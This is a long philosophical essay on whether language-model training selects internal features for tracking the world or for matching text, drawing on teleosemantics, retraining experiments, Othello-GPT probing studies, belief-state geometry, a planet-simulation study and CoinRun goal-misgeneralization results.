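The statistical reading of natural selection is more radical. Walsh, Matthen, Ariew and others developed it from 2002 onwards, and *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) defends it and works out its consequences for teleological theories. The reading depends on distinguishing the fitness of an individual from the fitness of a trait. Suppose that dark moths have three offspring on average and pale moths two. A bird ate one of the pale moths, another froze, and a third never found a mate. These events were causes of what happened to the population.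 The average of two offspring summarizes them but did not cause any of them. On the statistical reading, explanations by natural selection use such averages, while all the causes of evolution lie in the lives of individual organisms.

If this is right, teleological theories face two problems. First, they say that a trait's function causally explains why the trait exists, but if selection isn't a cause, "there was selection for pumping" only describes the combined result of many individual lives. Second, they need functions to set a standard that a particular organ or state can fail to meet, and an average doesn't set one. Ruth Millikan points out that sperm rarely do what they are for, and Karen Neander notes that an impairment could become typical during a pandemic.

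The defender can answer that a trait's fitness is different from how common the trait is. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* accepts this, but insists that a standard for representations has to come from a causal history. It proposes basing functions on how living things regulate themselves to survive and reproduce. A network in pre-training doesn't regulate itself in this way, so it is hard to see how the proposal could give its features functions.

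The statistical objection is weaker for training than for evolution. The training program computes an average, the gradient over a batch of passages, and changes the weights by a multiple of it, so the average is one of the causes of the new weights. In nature, nothing computes the average fitness of pale moths and adjusts the population accordingly. Someone could therefore accept the statistical reading of evolution and still think that training selects features causally.

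A cause doesn't have to appear as a number in the mechanism. The owner of an ice-cream stall may decide how much to order by looking only at last week's sales, but a heatwave can still be the reason she orders more. Similarly, the program calculates how the feature's activity goes together with the error (0.32), but never how well the feature tracks the bridge (0.8). A defender of the text-only view might conclude that tracking the bridge isn't a cause, but that doesn't follow from the missing calculation.

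### Right by one standard and wrong by another

Pluralism has a cost for anyone who wants to say when a feature misrepresents something. Suppose the first two reports, from accurate reporters, are both "open", so that the feature is positive. We can read this as a claim that the bridge is open or as a forecast that the third report will be "open". The two readings give different verdicts:

| Bridge | Third report | Probability | As a claim about the bridge | As a forecast of the report |
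|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | "open" | 88.9% | right | right |
| open | "closed" | 9.9% | right | wrong |
| closed | "open" | 0.1% | wrong | right |
| closed | "closed" | 1.1% | wrong | wrong |

The verdicts differ only in the 10% of cases where the third reporter makes a mistake. If training selected the feature both for tracking the bridge and for predicting the report, we can't tell from its history which verdict to accept.

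Artiga objects that Goode and Griffiths make content depend on the observer's purposes. Teleological theories were supposed to explain representation without appealing to anyone's interests, so he thinks their view gives up the project. He admits that the objection won't persuade people who already think the project is hopeless.

A more modest pluralist can avoid part of the objection. Our interests determine whether we ask about the bridge or the report, but not whether the bridge is open or whether tracking it helped the feature survive, so the causal claims are as objective as before. The pluralist does, however, give up the idea that the feature has one correct content, and can therefore call it mistaken only relative to a particular content.

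That loss may be tolerable for frogs, but Artiga cites Carolyn Price's worry that if we accept it for simple animals, it will be hard to keep it out of minds whose states seem to have quite specific contents. A woman who believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland has a belief about Poland, and she is wrong if the government has moved, however well her belief predicts what other people will write. If a theory of content can use only selection history, the pluralist can't explain why her belief should be judged by the facts about Poland rather than by how well it predicts text. If a language model kept answering "Warsaw" after the move, a pluralist could say that its feature was failing at one function, tracking the world, and doing well at another, predicting text.

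Even under pluralism, some descriptions are false. For example, training didn't select for responding to the vehicles that accompanied the digits. And if the reporters had only repeated rumours unrelated to the bridges, tracking the bridges would not help explain why training kept the feature, at any level of explanation.

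## What a counterfactual training experiment can show

Many of the disagreements so far are about what training would have kept under different conditions. Engineers can retrain a network on altered text and look at the result, whereas philosophers who write about frogs can only imagine the alternative. It is harder to say what such an experiment could settle, because its logic resembles a seriously flawed argument about the frog.

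### The target of selection argument

While frogs were evolving, the state that triggers the tongue occurred together with both dark moving specks and flies. The target of selection argument depends on which one the frog would have followed if the two had not occurred together. Frogs would not have evolved this detector if the specks had been pellets, and they would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like that. The state's link with flies is therefore more robust than its link with specks, so the state represents flies, and frogs find them by responding to specks.

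Artiga objects that this isn't Sober's test, although its defenders present it that way. To find out whether the polar bear's coat spread because it was warm, we imagine changing one property of the coat and keep everything else fixed, including the outcome that bears have this coat. We can't do this with the frog. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs with speck detectors would have starved, so we have to imagine frogs with a different detector, which changes the outcome as well as the cause.

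His other objection is that the argument relies on irrelevant facts. Suppose certain proteins make flies nourishing. If flies had lacked them, frogs might have evolved to catch other animals that had them, depending on whether those animals are poisonous or too fast and on how easily evolution could have rebuilt the frog's hunting mechanism. The argument implies that frogs represent the proteins if changing prey would have been easy, but flies if it would have been easier to go on catching flies and live on whatever else they contain. Artiga finds it very implausible that what a living frog represents depends on how hard some other animal would have been to catch.

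### What retraining holds fixed

An experimenter can keep a network's architecture, initial weights, learning rate, loss and passage order fixed and change only some of the text. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) calls this method "controlled rearing" and notes its long history in cognitive science. The rule that strengthens or weakens features stays the same, like the discs in Sober's toy.

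Whether retraining escapes Artiga's first objection depends on what the experimenter looks for. If she checks whether the *same* feature forms, she holds the outcome fixed, as we did with the coat. If she looks for whatever forms in its place, she faces the same problem as in the examples of the frogs and the red triangles. Suppose she replaces "capital" with an invented word throughout the corpus, and the new network builds a detector for the invented word. This shows that training can produce a similar feature from different words, but not that the original feature would have survived without the word "capital", because the new feature responds to different tokens.

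An experiment that starts with the feature already in place comes closer to the toy. The experimenter continues training twice from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, once with the original text and once with altered text. She then compares the feature's strength at the end of each run. This tests why training keeps an existing feature, though it can't show why the feature arose. The experiment also needs weight decay or some other pressure on unused weights.

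Artiga's second objection is somewhat weaker here because the experimenter specifies the altered condition and doesn't have to guess which possible world is nearest. The experimenter is also looking for a cause in the original training run, and can do so without claiming that the result determines what the feature represents.

But irrelevant circumstances can still affect the result. Suppose a researcher deletes every sentence that pairs "Warsaw" with "capital", and the feature no longer forms. There may have been too few remaining passages about embassies, or the network may have been too small to use them. The pairing was necessary for this network on this corpus, but the original feature may still have combined it with other evidence. She could check by adding more passages about embassies and training again. This doesn't help someone who wants to infer the feature's *content* from the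 result, because the content would then depend on how hard the alternatives were to learn.

### Changing the world and keeping the text

The most direct test for world-tracking would be to change the state of the bridges and leave every report as it was. Nobody needs to run this experiment, because training on the same corpus with the same settings and seed gives the same network.

A defender of the text-only view can count this as half of Sober's test and conclude that the bridges contribute nothing beyond what the text does.

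A defender of world-tracking can reply that the bridges could have an effect only through the reports, which the experiment holds fixed. Suppose an electrician flips a wall switch while a colleague keeps the current in the wire constant by other means. The lamp doesn't change, but she should conclude that the switch works through the current, not that it has nothing to do with the lamp. To measure the effect of the bridges, we have to let the reports respond to them, just as she has to let the current respond to the switch.

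A pluralist, who treats the bridge and the report as links in one chain, expects the same null result. All three views predict that the network will be the same, so the result can't support one over another.

This limits every other design too. An experimenter can affect pre-training only by changing the text, so her intervention can always be described entirely in terms of text. She can still separate a surface cue from a latent variable, because they correspond to different patterns in the corpus, but she can't separate the latent variable from the distal state behind it.

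### Making the reports copy one another

In the original example, three reporters each look at the bridge and are right with probability 0.9. Now suppose that all three copy a single source, which is right about each bridge with probability 0.9. Each report is as accurate as before, and the words "open" and "closed" are still equally common. But the third report now follows from the first with certainty. The table gives the lowest average loss on the third report:

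| What the prediction uses | Separate reporters | One copied source |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| the second report | 0.47 | 0 |
| the first two reports | 0.41 | 0 |
| the true state of the bridge | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With separate reporters, the state of the bridge predicts the next report better than the two earlier reports do, so a network gains by combining them into a better estimate of that state. When the reports are all copied from one source, repeating the previous word gives a perfect prediction, so the network gains nothing by inferring the state of the bridge, which would be a poorer guide even if known exactly. What the source wrote is still a latent variable, but any one report reveals it completely.

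A feature that combines the two reports should therefore have an advantage in the corpus with separate reporters but not in the one with copied reports. If it forms only in the first, training kept it because it pooled the reporters' evidence. If it forms equally well in both, it may have formed because this kind of network learns averaging easily.

In the copied corpus, the first two reports never disagree, so researchers would have to test a network on a kind of passage it has never seen to tell whether it combines them. In a gradual version that avoids this problem, the first two reporters look for themselves, and the third copies the second with probability r and otherwise looks for herself. Each reporter is still right 90% of the time.

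| Chance r that the third reporter copies | Loss using the second report | Loss using both | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.471 | 0.408 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.276 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combining feature matches the bridge equally well throughout this range, because it depends only on the first two reports. If it fades as r rises, matching the bridge isn't enough to keep a feature, and the match also has to help predict later words. Defenders of world-tracking can accept that, since they already agree the feature has to help with prediction.

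Researchers would need to measure late in training. At the start, the average of the feature's activity times the error is 0.32 when r is 0 but 0.41 when r is 1, because whenever the feature is active it agrees with the second report. Training therefore strengthens the feature faster at first when r is 1, the condition that makes it redundant. Its weight should fall below its weight in the r = 0 condition only once the network has learned to rely on the second report. Some of the feature may still remain, just as both redundant inputs contributed to the prediction in the earlier two-input model. A reduced influence of the first report on the network's predictions would therefore be a more realistic sign than a missing feature.

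Like the first design, this one can't show whether the separate reporters looked at the bridges or all repeated the same rumour with independent errors.

### Removing one cue

Researchers can also leave most of the corpus alone and break the link between a single cue and the latent variable. For the Warsaw feature, the two edits suggested at the outset were to delete the phrase about the capital but keep the embassies, and to scatter the phrase among unrelated passages. Between them, the two runs have four possible outcomes:

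| Forms without the phrase? | Forms from the phrase alone? | What this suggests about the original run |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | training kept the feature for tracking the latent variable |
| no | yes | training kept it for responding to the phrase |
| yes | yes | either kind of evidence was enough |
| no | no | training needed both kinds together |

To apply the table, the experimenter has to test the network on wordings that occur in neither corpus. Otherwise, a detector for the phrase alone would count as the same feature. If the same feature appears in both runs, retraining alone can't show what the original feature relied on.

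In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". They removed all 2,448 examples they could find from a corpus of about 100 million words and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. They trained small language models on the result, with three random seeds for each condition. Because their search might have missed some examples, they also ran a control in which they replaced 300 of the examples with a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days". This let them estimate how much a model could learn from a few hundred leftover examples.

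The models still recognized the construction well above chance. That result didn't show what they had learned it from, so the researchers then removed related constructions, such as "a few days is". An experiment on Warsaw would need the same second step. If the feature still forms without the phrase, the next corpus should also leave out mentions of the embassies.

The closest work on facts is *Rewriting History*, by Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025). They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have released the training text and many checkpoints. They looked for facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, that a model first got right at one checkpoint and still got right much later. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint, replaced the documents that mentioned both names in a fact with unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training with all the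 other documents in their original order. Without those documents, the models learned fewer of the facts, but still many more than a baseline of common answers would get right.

The rest can't simply be credited to a latent variable because, as Nadkarni and colleagues point out, a model may have met the same pairs of names in earlier text or connected them through a chain of other documents. The edit also removed more than a surface cue. A document that mentions both France and Paris may describe the French government at length, so deleting it removes evidence for the latent variable as well as the pairing of names. Other documents contain both names but have nothing to do with capitals.

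Editing only the phrase would be cleaner, but Nadkarni and colleagues warn that an edit of a few tokens may be too small to have a measurable effect. Large deletions change too much, including how common various words and subjects are. When the researchers removed every document that mentioned *either* name, the models didn't learn the facts at all, but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents in the stretch used for retraining.

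Artificial languages make it easier to change one thing at a time. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, generated text with simple machines that move at random from state to state and emit symbols as they go. They developed a way to control how often a chosen property occurs in the corpus. When they compared how common a property was with how well models learned it, without controlling its frequency, they reached wrong conclusions because other properties varied along with it. The experimenter also knows what the latent variable is, because she built it in. But real text may offer many more ways to reach the same prediction.

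### Using several corpora with different cues

An experiment can also change the cues altogether, instead of breaking the link between a cue and a latent variable. Imagine three corpora about the same bridges. In the first, reporters write "open" or "closed". The second describes only whether lorries arrived on time, and the third only the queue for the ferry. A detector for the word "closed" is useless in the second and third.

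Researchers could train a network on all three corpora and look for a single feature that it uses for all of them. A state that is active for closed bridges in every corpus wouldn't be enough to show this, since three separate detectors could add up to that pattern without later computation using the sum.

A further round of training would reveal more. Suppose the engineers add a new regularity to passages from the first two corpora, for example that a hotel by the river is full whenever the bridge is closed, and continue training on them. They then give the network a passage about ferry queues and test whether it predicts that the hotel is full. If it does, the best explanation is that training linked the new regularity to an internal feature that all three kinds of passage activate. No particular word can be responsible, because the ferry passages don't use the same words as the other two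 kinds.

The shared variable could still be a rumour that reached every writer, or just a gloomy tone whenever traffic is bad. The experimenter could rule out the second possibility by adding passages about bad traffic that the bridge didn't cause.

A network trained on varied text may still use surface cues. Dalla Riva proves that adding prediction tasks can force a model to distinguish more states of the world, but never lets it merge states it had to distinguish for the old tasks without predicting worse on them. If one corpus has different continuations for a flooded bridge and a bridge under repair, the best predictor for all three corpora still has to distinguish them. Detectors for particular cues should therefore survive alongside a shared feature, and finding them wouldn't be evidence against the shared feature.

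### Why a feature is kept and what it is used for

In most experiments on the features of language models, researchers remove or alter a feature in a trained model, without retraining it, and see what happens to the output. This shows what the model uses the feature for, which may not be why training kept it.

In the two-input model, removing the first input after training reduces the output from 1 to 0.2, but retraining without it brings the output back to 1. The trained model relies heavily on that input, even though a model trained without it can produce the same output.

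A feature's current use can also differ from the reason training first kept it. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, so watching birds fly doesn't reveal why feathers first spread. Likewise, pre-training might keep a feature because it helps to predict news reports, and post-training might then connect it to answers about geography. An intervention on the finished model would show the later use, which doesn't reveal why pre-training kept the feature.

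Williams proposes an intervention of this kind to test whether a model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals or on the pattern in which their names occur together. Researchers would adjust the activations at one layer to fit the real relation more closely, do the same for the pattern of names in a separate run, and compare how much each change helped. The model relies on whichever correspondence improves its performance more when tightened, or harms it more when loosened.

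The test requires that the two correspondences differ somewhere, or nobody could tighten one without the other. Williams thinks they probably do, because "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". The test also requires the right measure of success, because the same adjustment might succeed by one measure and fail by another. For Williams, a model that has only been pre-trained succeeds by producing probable tokens, and a model that has also been tuned on human ratings succeeds by giving accurate answers.

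Williams finds a partial precedent in a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues. They shifted two models' activations for city names towards or away from the values that fitted the cities' true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in. But the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, even though the models had only been pre-trained. They also didn't try adjusting a rival correspondence.

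Williams's test can separate the latent variable and the distal state from the crude pairing of names, but even a complete version could not separate them from each other. Well-informed writers have in mind the same capitals that an atlas lists, so improving the fit with one also improves the fit with the other.

The adjustment would also have to be tested during training to show anything about selection. Researchers could repeat it at a series of checkpoints and see which correspondence was helping while the feature was growing. If the fit with real capitals improved predictions at that stage, and retraining without the relevant evidence stopped the feature from growing, the two methods would support the same causal explanation.

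### Recognizing the same feature in another run

All these designs assume that researchers can tell whether a feature in one network is the same as a feature in another. This is hard in practice, partly because two networks trained from the same seed differ by more than the effect of the experimenter's edit.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a network, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two end up as clearly different networks. Rewriting a sentence in the corpus also changes the weights, so it will alter the rest of training whether or not the sentence had anything to do with the feature. Even without an edit, Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from identical runs, which they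 attributed to how training divides work among many chips.

The remedy is to repeat each condition several times and compare how often the feature forms. If it forms in nine of ten runs on the original corpus and in two of ten on the altered one, the edit probably mattered. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated their runs three to five times. A few runs may be enough for coarse comparisons. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to an existing set of small language models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training usually took a very similar course, apart from some outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise found very similar large-scale structure in four small models trained from different seeds, and some differences it did not explain.

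Single features are harder to compare than large-scale structure. Researchers often look for them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary depends on the autoencoder's own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same layer of the same language model using different seeds, and only 30% of the entries recurred. A feature that seems to be missing from a retrained model may therefore still be in the model but have no entry in the new dictionary.

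Smaller dictionaries are more repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), about 92% of entries had a match under another seed when the dictionary had 512 entries, 87% when it had 4,096, and 55% when it had 32,768. But a small dictionary may have no entry for something as specific as Poland's capital.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable entries, which recur across runs, carry most of the information that matters for prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms and have little effect individually. Researchers who compared surface cues with latent variables using only the entries they could match across runs could therefore discard many detectors for particular words and overestimate how much of the network tracks latent variables. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups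 of unstable entries can reflect structure that recurs, even though different autoencoders divide it up differently, so it may be safer to compare groups of directions than single ones.

Two features can match in direction but affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied an image model, recommends separately testing whether removing each of the two matched features changes the output in the same way. Another option is a *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary for several networks at once and measures how strongly each entry is represented in each network. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through the checkpoints of a training run, and researchers could try using them to compare an original network with a retrained one.

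For small experiments, it may be simplest to identify a feature by what it does. In the bridge example, any direction would count as the feature, whichever neurons carry it, if it is positive after two reports of "open", negative after two of "closed" and near zero after one of each, and if removing it changes the prediction of the third report. Identifying the feature this way also makes Artiga's first objection easier to answer, because the experimenter has said in advance what counts as the same outcome.

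The compute needed for retraining limits these experiments. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) called retraining on altered text the classic way to show causation, but "highly impractical" for large pre-trained models. Misra and Mahowald avoided the problem by training small models, and Nadkarni and colleagues by retraining for only a few hundred steps at a time. Such short retraining makes it hard to choose a starting checkpoint. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances matter much less later in training, so a late checkpoint gives a cleaner comparison between the original and altered text. But by then the network may already have the feature whose formation the experimenter wanted to explain.

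## Evidence on whether training keeps hidden variables or surface cues

Researchers need to know what the latent variables are to tell whether training kept one or a surface cue. They have to guess in ordinary text, so much of the evidence comes from games, simulated planets and other artificial data whose generating process they know.

### A board behind the moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times since they were placed.

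Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, the network that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its only input was the list of squares played, one token per square, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

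The researchers also tested whether the network had memorized games. They removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. The network was therefore not just repeating whole games from memory, but it could still have relied on shorter patterns of moves.

Next, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, while probes of an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of them. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, differing from its legal moves by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The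 edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average difference was 0.06 moves. No transcript in the training data could have led to those boards, so the predictions can't have come from memorising what usually follows them.

The probe that succeeded was nonlinear, so it may have computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to "flip" a disc in the network's representation and change its predictions.

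Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a probe can get many squares right from where the players put their discs, without tracking which discs changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how accurate a prediction based only on those placements can be. The linear black-or-white probe did worse than this prediction, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes the colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered 92% of what the colour changes add. That is good evidence for a latent variable, since the colour changes are the part of the board that no single move reveals.

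Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on both ordinary games and games in which the tokens for the squares were scrambled. The network's board codes for the two kinds of game pointed in unrelated directions, with a similarity of 0.03, but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98, against 0.68 for random codes. The structure of the code therefore doesn't depend on particular tokens, but the two kinds of game don't activate the same feature, since the directions don't match without the rotation.

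None of this evidence can show whether training kept a feature because it tracks the board or because it tracks the text. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the moves and the rules together determine a unique board at every step, so two games with the same moves can't have different boards. Text about the world is different, because two passages can contain the same reports about a bridge when it is open in one case and closed in the other. A defender of the text-only view can therefore say that training kept a useful function of the tokens, and a defender of world-tracking can reply that this function is the board.

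### Many local rules

More recent work examines whether the network computes the board and the legal moves with one general method or with many small rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about particular squares. In the fifth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond when a move on one particular square is legal along one particular line.

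The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete, so the network must also have other ways to find the move.

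The rules in the fifth layer are about discs on the board, and the network has to work out the discs before it can apply them, so these rules don't by themselves show that it relies on surface cues. Local rules also seem to help it work out the discs. Singh and colleagues quote an example from earlier research, a neuron with roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule checks whether two squares are occupied but not who occupies them, so it will sometimes be wrong.

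A feature built from fallible rules can still track a latent variable, as the bridge feature does with two fallible reports. A transformer's architecture also makes such rules hard to avoid. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time as a person would and has to combine many partial clues in parallel.

Some shortcuts predict legal moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that gave the right legal moves with the first layer that gave the right board. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few squares are still empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board code late in the game still changed the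 predictions as expected, so the network seems to use the board and the shortcuts at once, just as the small model used both of its redundant inputs.

The network is also least reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the network relying more on approximate cues when they are usually good enough, but the mistakes could also come from having more moves to keep track of.

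### A hidden state that the tokens never reveal

In Othello, the tokens determine the hidden variable exactly. Usually, tokens only make some hidden states more probable than others, and the best a predictor can do is calculate the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These probabilities are an ideal observer's *belief state*.

Suppose the bridge can change overnight, keeping its state with probability 0.8, and one reporter visits each day and is right with probability 0.9. If b is the observer's current probability that the bridge is open, the probability before the next report is

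0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)

The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update this probability with the report. Starting from 0.5, the report "open" raises it to 0.9. If the next day's report is "closed", it falls to 0.24. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the observer ends at 0.76. The probability that the third report will be "open" is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so a network that only counted words would predict badly.

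A belief state is a single number when there are two hidden states and a point in a triangle when there are three. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes transformers trained on the output of hidden processes of this kind. For one such process, Mess3, an ideal observer's possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. The researchers recorded the trained network's activations after many sequences, looked for a two-dimensional view of them that matched the predicted beliefs, and found one that closely resembled the fractal. A closer match also went with a lower loss, as one would expect if training kept the pattern because it improved predictions, but this correlation doesn't show that later computation used the pattern.

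This is better evidence for latent variables than a high score on next-token prediction, because the points in the fractal depend on the whole sequence, not on any single token. But the beliefs depend only on the tokens and the probabilities of the process. After "open" and then "closed", the ideal observer's probability is 0.24 whether the bridge is open or closed. A network that copied the ideal observer perfectly would therefore vary with the bridge only as far as the reports did. If a rumour changed in the same way as the bridge, a network trained on reports of the rumour would have the same geometry.

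### Planets without forces

A model can predict a process well without using the variables a scientist would use to describe it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets moving around suns according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict their positions. It predicted the paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using forces to predict the paths.

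The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers fitted formulas to these predictions and found laws that did not resemble Newton's and differed between parts of the data. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of task-specific rules of thumb.

The simulation makes this result less surprising. Newton's formula for the force is

F = G · M · m / r²

where M is the mass of the sun, m is the mass of the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet follows a simple closed curve around its sun. Kepler described such curves long before anyone had a formula for the force. A network can likewise extend a curve from its earlier positions without calculating what causes it. The planet's mass m has almost no effect on the path around a much heavier sun, so accurate prediction gives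 training almost no reason to keep a feature that tracks it, even though the force depends on it.

The network therefore did not need force, a hidden variable of the simulation. Force might have become useful if the training data had included other kinds of questions that depended on it, as many kinds of sentences depend on which city is the capital.

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network generalizes by board, two games that reach the same board should usually get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. Instead, the networks tended to treat boards alike when they had the same set of legal next moves, even if their discs differed.

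This result is compatible with the experiments that found a board code and altered it, although the two seem to conflict. The network could use the board code to calculate the legal moves, and further training could then build on the legal moves because they are closer to the output. The original training rewarded the network only for predicting moves, so a feature it kept for that purpose need not be easy to use for anything else.

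So the failure to generalize shows what new learning picks up most easily, but not why training kept the earlier feature. Li and colleagues had found and altered a representation of the board that the model used. Nobody in the planet study had done this for the force, so the evidence against a force variable is stronger.

### A coin that was always in the same place

The experiment closest to Sober's toy uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that went for the coin would have received the same rewards as one that went to the end.

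When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent often missed it and ran to the end. They then trained new agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. Agents trained with a larger share ignored the coin less often.

Moving the coin after training shows which cue the original agent relied on. Retraining with the coin in random places shows that the agent relied on that cue because the coin and the end of the level had always occurred together. Retraining alone would show only that different levels produce a different agent, which is the difficulty Artiga raised about the frog.

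The reward depended on the coin, not on reaching the end, yet training produced an agent that headed for the end, like the frog that snaps at specks. Heading for the end did help the agent get the reward, because the coin was there. This is a problem for the argument that training must produce features that track whatever success depends on. Similarly, we can't infer which variables a network uses to predict tokens from the fact that the loss depends only on tokens.

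Agents can learn to pursue the coin even if it doesn't appear everywhere during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Agents trained on these levels also collected coins placed anywhere else. This modest variation was enough to make "go to the end" an unreliable rule, while "go to the coin" always worked.

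The examples that separate the two don't all have to carry a reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was trained on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards. With a learning algorithm designed for the purpose, it learned to go for the coin. The agent could learn from the new levels that the coin and the end were different things, but not which of them the reward had depended on.

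CoinRun is a game with rewards, so its results don't necessarily apply to pre-training. A text predictor receives feedback on every token, while the agent receives a reward only when it finds the coin, so the agent may have less evidence about what matters. Still, the logic of the experiment applies wherever two cues are correlated and there is a way to separate them in the training data.

### Expert games and random walks

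Something similar happens in networks that only predict tokens. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on games from human championships. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and probes recovered the board less accurately than they did from the copy trained on random games, with errors on at least 9.4% of squares. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two copies with a harder test, which checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after different sequences of opening moves that led to the same board. The network trained on random games usually did, but the one trained on championship games usually didn't.

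They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones during games. The network trained on random games kept producing almost perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately. Its predictions seem to have depended on familiar sequences of moves as well as on the resulting board.

But the two networks differed in more than the style of play. The championship network had about 112,000 training games and the other had 20 million. With so little data, a network might have learned cheaper cues even if the players had moved at random. (Marty and colleagues' argument that more data can make a complex rule worth learning would predict this.)

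A comparison in the same study makes data size a less likely explanation. Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and trained transformers on lists of turns that led from one place to another. One corpus contained the shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third contained random walks. They then tested whether each transformer could still reach its destination when they replaced 10% of its turns with other legal ones.

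| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations after different routes to one place (0 to 1) | Valid routes despite 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| shortest, altered distances | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn. The second network did no better than the first on the last two tests, even though it was much larger and its training corpus was more than ten times as large. Training on random walks improved the results on those tests, but that corpus was also the largest, so a cleaner experiment would hold the number of routes fixed.

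Probes showed that the networks trained on shortest routes carried information about the current location, but the networks' predictions also depended on the route taken to reach it.

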